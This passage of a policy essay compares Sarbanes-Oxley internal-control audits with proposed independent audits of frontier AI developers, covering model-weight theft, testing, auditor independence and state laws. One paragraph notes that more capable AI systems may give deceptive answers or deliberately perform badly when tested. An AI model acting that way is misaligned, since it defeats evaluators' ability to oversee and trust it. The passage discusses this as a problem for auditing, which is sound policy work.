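Materiality is the first difficulty. The nearest legal measure is the definition of catastrophic risk in the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly, which sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work will "materially contribute" to such harm, so it relies on the word that the auditor needs to define. A theft also kills nobody by itself. One expert might put the chance that it leads to a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 20, and there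 is no record of similar thefts to show who is closer.

AS5 offers a partial solution. It treats fraud by senior management as a sign of a material weakness, whatever the amount. Regulators could likewise treat the theft of any model above a certain level of ability as material, regardless of what the thief does with it. The auditor would then have to judge only how likely a theft is. Someone other than the developer would have to set the levels, though, because companies currently set their own and could take a model out of the audit by redefining them.

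Choosing where to test also works differently for AI. The tool importer's auditor could skip the five smallest sites because together they could not cause a material error. An AI developer's auditor cannot skip a site for being small, because a single copy of the weights is the whole model. That auditor can save effort only by skipping less capable models or controls that duplicate others.

Timing also matters more for AI safety controls. A monthly comparison with the bank statement can catch a theft of cash well before the annual report. An alarm that staff review once a month is nearly useless against someone copying a model, because the company can't get the copy back. Controls that prevent model theft therefore matter far more than those that detect it afterward.

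Next, the auditor tests whether the controls work. In AS2's examples, an auditor repeated a daily check on 25 items. If all 25 pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That may be good enough for routine invoices, where other checks will catch some errors. To show that a control fails less than once in 1,000 times, the auditor would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. Even those tests would be weak evidence that the control could stop a determined attacker, who behaves differently from ordinary staff. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial testing, in which hired specialists search for unexpected weaknesses instead of working through a list.

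Suppose the auditor finds that 6 of the 40 people with access to the weights changed jobs months ago but kept their access. Nobody misused it. One auditor might call this a material weakness, and another might call it an administrative lapse that the company fixed in an afternoon. AS5 would require them to ask whether another control made up for the lapse and how large the resulting loss could be, but answering the second question takes a measure that AI safety frameworks lack. The auditor would also have to assess the whole year, because Section 404's year-end snapshot would not be enough for weights.

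Someone has to write the missing standard. RAND outlines several ways to do this for AI security, including government-enforced rules for high-risk developers, government approval of developers whose AI is used by federal agencies, and an industry consortium that certifies its members.

### Where the comparison is weakest

About 2,700 companies now need an auditor's opinion on their controls, and even that many were too few to show whether Section 404 reduced fraud. The White House accord has six signatories. If each had a 5 percent chance of a serious incident every year, the chance of five years with no incident at any of them would be about 21 percent. If good audits halved that yearly risk, the chance would be about 47 percent. Five years without an incident would therefore be only weak evidence that the audits worked. With so few companies, though, inspectors could review every audit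 instead of a sample, and regulators could fit the requirements to each company.

The harms also differ. When an auditor misses an error in the accounts, the company can correct it later, and investors can sue. In the studies of restating companies, about two thirds had received no warning from their controls reports. Regulators have tolerated that record for an accounting rule, but it would be alarming for a check on weapons-related abilities. An adverse opinion under Section 404 also doesn't stop a company from doing anything. If a harm may be irreversible, the check has to come before release, or before internal use if the model could act dangerously inside the company. Many AI failures can be fixed by repairing a faulty filter or withdrawing a model, and a yearly report may be good enough for those.

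Accounting rules are also much more stable than AI models. The COSO framework was ten years old when Congress passed Section 404, while Anthropic has revised its scaling policy several times in 2026. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each conclusion to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. AS5 has a more modest version of this idea in its rule for unchanged computer programs, but AI developers change their models so often that the rule would save them little.

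Unlike invoices, AI models can also change their behavior in response to a test. Brundage and colleagues expect that more capable systems may increasingly give deceptive answers or deliberately perform badly. Auditors may also have to use AI for the checking. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which required examining about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. METR gave much of the analysis to AI agents and spent about $400,000 on computing credits, but still doubted whether the agents' findings were true. It also had to ask OpenAI, the company under investigation, several times to raise its usage limits.

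### Proposals modeled on financial audit, and their critics

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched in January 2026 to promote outside audits of AI developers. Its main proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, has dozens of coauthors, including several from METR and Apollo Research who could expect to do some of this work. The paper calls for auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. It argues that tests of a single model can miss risks that come from how a company runs it.

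The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The proposal places METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report at about this level. The second level, which is the near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to confidential material and less trust in the company's statements. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, which is more than financial auditors, who give only reasonable assurance, have ever offered.

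Others also recommend the accounting model. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) argues that AI companies now resemble companies before 2002, because they report on themselves with no required outside check and no personal liability for false claims. Gadinis thinks AI companies already have many of the right procedures but lack an independent written standard. He points to the international accounting standards board, which began in 1973 as a club of professional bodies and became independent of the industry only in 2001, after the SEC had refused to recognize its rules without reform. The 28 years this took also show how slow the process can be.

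Brundage and colleagues want to borrow from financial audit, but they also criticize it. They cite Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company, to show what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. Auditors serving an industry with six leading developers would be in that position from the start. They also warn of box-ticking and of a gap between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors promise. They call for new ways of paying auditors, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms.

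Cotra's more basic objection is that AI developers give an auditor little to verify cleanly. If she is right, an audit could confirm that a company followed its own procedure without showing that the procedure made anyone safer. Cunningham notes much the same problem with controls over accounts, but accounting at least has an agreed definition of a misstatement.

Thomas prefers another financial model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. An AI version would employ its own examiners, so developers could not choose who examined them. A charge on computing providers would pay for it, so the examiners would not depend on the developers for income, as auditors depend on their clients. Independent members would outnumber industry members on its board, as they do at FINRA by 12 to 10.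 Thomas expects such a body to write one adequate set of rules and then stop unless the supervising agency can step in and write its own. Developers could still influence the rules, but this plan deals with the payment problem more directly than most audit proposals.

### Starting strict or starting light

Congress and the PCAOB began with strict requirements under Section 404 and later cut them back. The first audits pushed companies to repair neglected controls, but the cost of those audits helped turn the delays for small companies into permanent exemptions. Cheaper first audits might have led to fewer exemptions, though nobody can test that.

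US states are doing the reverse with AI. California began by requiring published frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois has added audits. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as a sign that regulation is moving from transparency to verification. The Illinois law shows that lawmakers can tighten light rules without waiting for a catastrophe. The process is still slow, since Illinois's first audits will come two years after California's law took effect. A federal law could also override both state laws.

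An online essay, *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, argues for strict rules from the start. Outsiders would set the safety standard, and a developer could release a model only after an independent audit found that it met the standard. Competitive pressure can weaken a company's own promises, but the essay argues that it could not weaken a standard set this way. The argument is strongest for irreversible harms. But a strict rule needs something definite to enforce. In 2002 Congress could rely on settled accounting rules, a published framework for controls and large firms of trained auditors, and the first audits still went badly. A demanding audit of AI safety based on vague criteria would probably produce checklists, as those audits did.

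A mixed approach looks more promising than either. Lawmakers can be strict now about matters that need no new science, such as access for evaluators, records of safety decisions, and a ban on using a dangerous model before an independent party has checked its safeguards. They can leave the testing methods loose at first and tighten them through inspection as evaluators learn what works. Even this approach needs a basic standard. The PCAOB produced AS2 about 20 months after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and it could draw on a mature profession. Illinois's first audit duty is about 13 months away, and Levi and colleagues do not name a body to write the standard.
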